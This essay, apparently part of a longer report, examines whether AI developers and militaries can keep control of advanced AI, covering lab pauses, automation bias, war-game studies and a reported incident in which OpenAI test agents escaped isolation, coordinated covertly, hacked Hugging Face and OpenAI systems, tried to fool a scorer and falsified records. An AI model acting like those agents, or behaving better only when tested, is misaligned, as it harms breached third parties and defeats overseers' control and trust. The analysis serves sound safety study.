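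Anthropic has postponed the full internal use of one model and now waits 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The three recent internal models that METR described finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. If new models keep arriving every five or six weeks, a 14-day wait would leave researchers without the newest one about a third of the time. A 90-day wait would keep them at least two models behind.

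### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This is almost what the race model predicts, since a team can give up some of its lead to take precautions when it is comfortably ahead, but not when the race is close. The promise is therefore weakest when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. The delay in November doesn't contradict the new policy. Anthropic may have thought it was far enough ahead to lose six weeks, or it may have decided that the danger justified the loss anyway, but its public statements don't make clear which.

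The same policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and METR's report. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stands. If Cotra is right, Anthropic crossed a threshold it had set for itself, and an outside evaluator said so publicly before the company did.

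In his November essay, quoted by KTVU, Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Both of OpenAI's training pauses ended within weeks. AI companies have shown that they will accept weeks of delay, lose some revenue and use good engineers' time to keep control of their systems. None has yet had to choose between keeping control and staying in the race, and Anthropic's February policy is fairly frank about which it expects it would choose.

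### Asking everyone to slow down

AI companies say they could do more to slow down if their rivals did the same. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who was in the lead. It proposed a system for laboratories in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others had done so. In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported him. President Trump disagreed, as did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

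The trading firms that asked for kill switches at the exchange similarly wanted a precaution that would burden every competitor equally. But calling for a slowdown commits a company to little, and a company near the front has a selfish reason to do it, because a slowdown protects its position. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was inside Anthropic measuring how much its AI development was speeding up.

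The 14-day wait is better evidence that the builders' difficulty is real. UNN reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, the 46 to 76 day gap roughly measures the caution that Anthropic thinks it can't exercise alone. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later. For now, Amodei thinks a longer wait is safer and has the authority to impose one, but hasn't done it. People who expect competition to weaken control have been predicting this kind of behavior since Sotala and Yampolskiy.

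The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is weaker evidence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it. Nvidia signed it along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company, and probably would not have if the accord had required anyone to slow down. The companies may have wanted common standards so that none of them lost by being careful. They may equally have wanted to avoid a law, since the president was offering to let them police themselves. Trump had said days earlier that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reports.

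A coordinated slowdown would require each company to know how fast the others were going. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted evidence about its own pace because the details could help other developers speed up. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a roadmap, but conceded that they make METR's work harder for others to check. He is probably right that the details would help rivals, but a rival deciding whether to slow down alongside Anthropic would want to see them first.

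## Whether an actor that wants control can tell if it has it

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work in 2026 partly to regain control they thought they already had. Any organisation can wrongly believe it has control, so deployment risk remains even if every armed force and company wants control. An organisation can end up with AI it can't keep within its limits in four ways: it can knowingly release an uncontrolled system, trust a system it shouldn't, gradually loosen the limits, or find that a system has exceeded them during testing or internal use.

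### Releasing it knowingly

Like James Miller's desperate ruler, a leader who believes he can't control a system may still release it if he fears something else more, usually defeat. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the belief that a country has to drop safety oversight to win the AI race. He expects this belief to lead rival states such as the United States and China, each wanting to be first, to deploy systems they can't control. He also thinks they would gain little, since the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

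A lead that short is a poor reason to give up safety, but a frightened leader may do so anyway. If he thinks the first superintelligent system will settle the contest, two months is enough. Abiri writes about rules, however, and a country can relax its rules without anyone releasing a system they think is unsafe. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competition, though it wasn't facing anything like defeat in a war.

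Better tests wouldn't block this route, because the leader already knows whether he has control. Requiring him to get other people's consent would help, and so would a way for him to check that his rivals were holding back too.

### Trusting it too much

An actor can trust a machine too much even without a rival, because checking it takes time and people who have seen it be right many times have an incentive to stop. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies "automation bias."

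Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this tendency with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed AI or human teammate, described as an analyst if human, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

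When the adviser was an AI, people with the least familiarity with AI changed their answer about 19% of the time. This rose to 29% for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% for those with the most. A broader measure that included knowledge and experience showed a similar pattern, rising from 20% to 25% and then falling to 16%. So a little exposure to AI may make people rely on it more than no exposure would. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The participants were also members of the public who had nothing at stake.

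Soldiers may be less likely than the public to accept wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

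Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it includes those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who trusts a system because somebody tested it can't know more about the system than the tester does.

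Kahn and colleagues didn't measure whether people miss a danger that the AI fails to mention, an error that may matter more with a very capable system. They cite a review that found people make more errors of trust when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for superintelligent AI, its owners, much like the Patriot crews, would be worse at noticing its mistakes because it made so few.

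An organisation can also build misplaced trust into its rules, even if none of its staff is unusually credulous. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge targets suggested by Lavender. They think the way it was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, training the officers to be more sceptical would not have changed much.

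One way to prevent mistaken trust is to plant errors and see who catches them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. An army could mix false targets into an AI's recommendations, but it could plant only the kinds of error it already knew about.

### Passing the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected when a laboratory was testing their emissions and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Researchers found the difference by measuring cars on the road. An AI model could learn to recognise tests and behave better in them, which would mislead its testers even if nobody had programmed it to do so.

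Models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether conversations and records of agents' work came from tests or real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. A buyer therefore can't be sure that a model will behave as well in real use as it did in a test.

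The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also reasoning about a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they worked for days to satisfy a check they believed the automatic scorer would make. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the effort gained them nothing. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, these agents misbehaved during the test. But they show that a model's beliefs about how it will be scored can influence much of what it does, even when those beliefs are wrong.

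A trial can also mislead when the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a system behaves dangerously only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 tasks, and only half the times it comes up. A trial of 5,000 tasks has a 78% chance of showing no dangerous behaviour. If an army then gives the system a million tasks a year, it should expect about 50 dangerous failures a year.

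In OpenAI's test, bad behaviour was spread unevenly across tasks. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed while planning together. If OpenAI had tested only the other 700, it might have seen very little of this behaviour. A peacetime military trial could miss it in the same way, because commanders in war sometimes give orders that nobody can carry out, and the trial might include few of those. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A buyer who gives the same model different instructions and tools can't count on the same result.

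To block this route, a buyer would need tests that look like ordinary work, continued checks after deployment, and a way to examine the model that doesn't depend on its behaviour. Researchers don't yet have a reliable method for the last.

### What models do in war games

Researchers can't test an AI's behaviour in a real nuclear crisis, so they use war games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but later ones have also behaved alarmingly.

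Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which didn't have to match its action. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one and told only that side. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Full nuclear attacks were rare but happened. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession or withdrew.

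Deadlines changed the models' behaviour a lot. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a deadline. It played only 12 games against them, though, so the exact percentages mean little. Payne describes a model, evidently GPT-5.2, that seemed passive until it faced defeat at a deadline and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would probably have worried that it was too timid.

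Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study with simpler questions, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied details such as the country that the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the scenario described the country's survival as at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

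Five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. Individual answers are more consistent than that figure suggests, because a model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. But a general in a crisis may ask only once, and he won't know whether he got the usual answer.

These studies can't show what a model would do in command of real forces. Payne's simulation put no real armies or citizens at risk, and the models may have treated the crisis as fiction. Jensen and colleagues offered a fixed list of options and say that the format isn't meant to reproduce how anyone uses such models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, so a model is more likely to draft the options than to choose one. The studies are better evidence that a model's advice can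 change with a deadline, a country's name or a second attempt, which should worry a buyer who wants predictability.

### Loosening the limits

An organisation that distrusts AI can still lose control of it gradually, for example by repeatedly raising an agent's spending limit to save money. Suppose a company accepts any change that adds no more than half a percentage point to its yearly chance of a serious failure. Twenty such changes could raise that chance by ten points, an increase nobody would have approved in one step.

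Needing fewer staff can also make the change hard to undo. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell that handled urgent targets needed over 2,000 support staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps using the Maven targeting system later performed about as well with 20 people. If that corps came to distrust the system, it would have to find and train the additional staff before it could return to the old method.

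A company could prevent this by adding up the risk from all its changes instead of judging each one alone. It could also make permissions expire, so that someone has to justify renewing them. Both measures require someone to monitor the system. In the GAO's survey, three of the ten Pentagon officials didn't know whether anyone would.

### The agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing. Developers have good reason to give models dangerous tasks, because they need to know what a model can do before they choose safeguards. OpenAI therefore ran its hacking tests with fewer protections than its products have. It wanted to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and believed it had done so.

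METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

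No person had told the agents to do any of this. Some refused, but many joined the attack even after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical or outside their task. One agent stopped because it might harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to. A developer that tests agents one at a time could easily miss this, because an agent that respects a limit when it works alone may ignore it in a group.

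OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. They had been leaving one another messages since May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen one agent leaving messages and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the security team repaired the system after an outage the agents had caused, then let testing resume. The leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

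Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after another alarm. It already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but hadn't been running it on these tests. It later estimated that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

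Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had got into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests that went back to April, so these breaches also took months to come to light. These firms wanted to contain their models and failed to, even though they employ some of the best-informed people in the world on this subject.

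OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and now requires the monitoring software whenever it trains or tests its strongest models with tools. After the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This pause rule may be the most useful change, because in June the test would continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

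### Whether small failures teach enough

Someone who trusts these firms to learn could argue that the incident did more good than harm. The agents killed nobody, and Hugging Face lost limited data. OpenAI learned that its containment was weak, paused training, and moved staff and computing power to safety. On this view, if agents keep failing in small ways first, everyone who builds or buys them will demand better control before a failure becomes a catastrophe.

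The response in August supports this argument, but the months before it don't. The warnings in May and June involved even less harm, and OpenAI didn't learn enough from them. It acted effectively only after the problem had hurt another company and become public. Knight Capital had similarly ignored 97 emails on the morning of its disaster.

OpenAI's later record is mixed too, since its new precautions didn't prevent the September lapse that led to its second pause. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent repeats. So although the incident clearly strengthened OpenAI's desire for control, it's not certain that anyone knows how to achieve it.

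Other firms can learn from OpenAI's mistakes only if they can find out what caused them. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, and the two agreed on its seven questions. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards worked. The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the main model, interview staff and search the training data. Developers will be reluctant to allow this because it could reveal trade secrets.

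### Hidden and irreversible failures

People can't learn from a failure they don't see. METR found that agents had falsified the record of at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The examples were small and obvious tests, but METR can't rule out that it missed better ones. There was so much to read that the investigators had to leave most of it to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They had begun to develop the means to hide their actions, but showed little sign of wanting to hide them from their developers.

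OpenAI could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing. A more capable system might plan without writing its plans down, or write something misleading. Fixing the faults people find could then leave mostly hidden ones. Suppose a system has 90 visible faults and 10 hidden ones, and engineers find and fix 95% of the visible faults but only 5% of the hidden ones. About 14 faults remain, and two thirds of them are hidden. Because the company sees far fewer incidents, it has good reason to feel safer and may give the system more freedom.

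An organisation also has to survive its failures to learn from them. Suppose it needs five serious failures before it understands how to control its AI, and each has a 10% chance of doing irreversible harm. Its chance of avoiding irreversible harm in all five is only 59%. An arms manufacturer can test a faulty missile on a range, but no equivalent site exists for a system that can copy itself onto other computers or start a war.

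The best answer to this is that weaker systems come first. Their failures should do less harm, so a careful developer could learn most of what it needs before it builds anything that could cause a catastrophe. This works if each model is only a little more capable than the last and fails in similar ways, and if the developer understands one failure before it moves on. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. After its agents' first improper message in May, it also took about ten weeks to understand properly what they were doing. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next, which would have been about eight weeks too short in this case.
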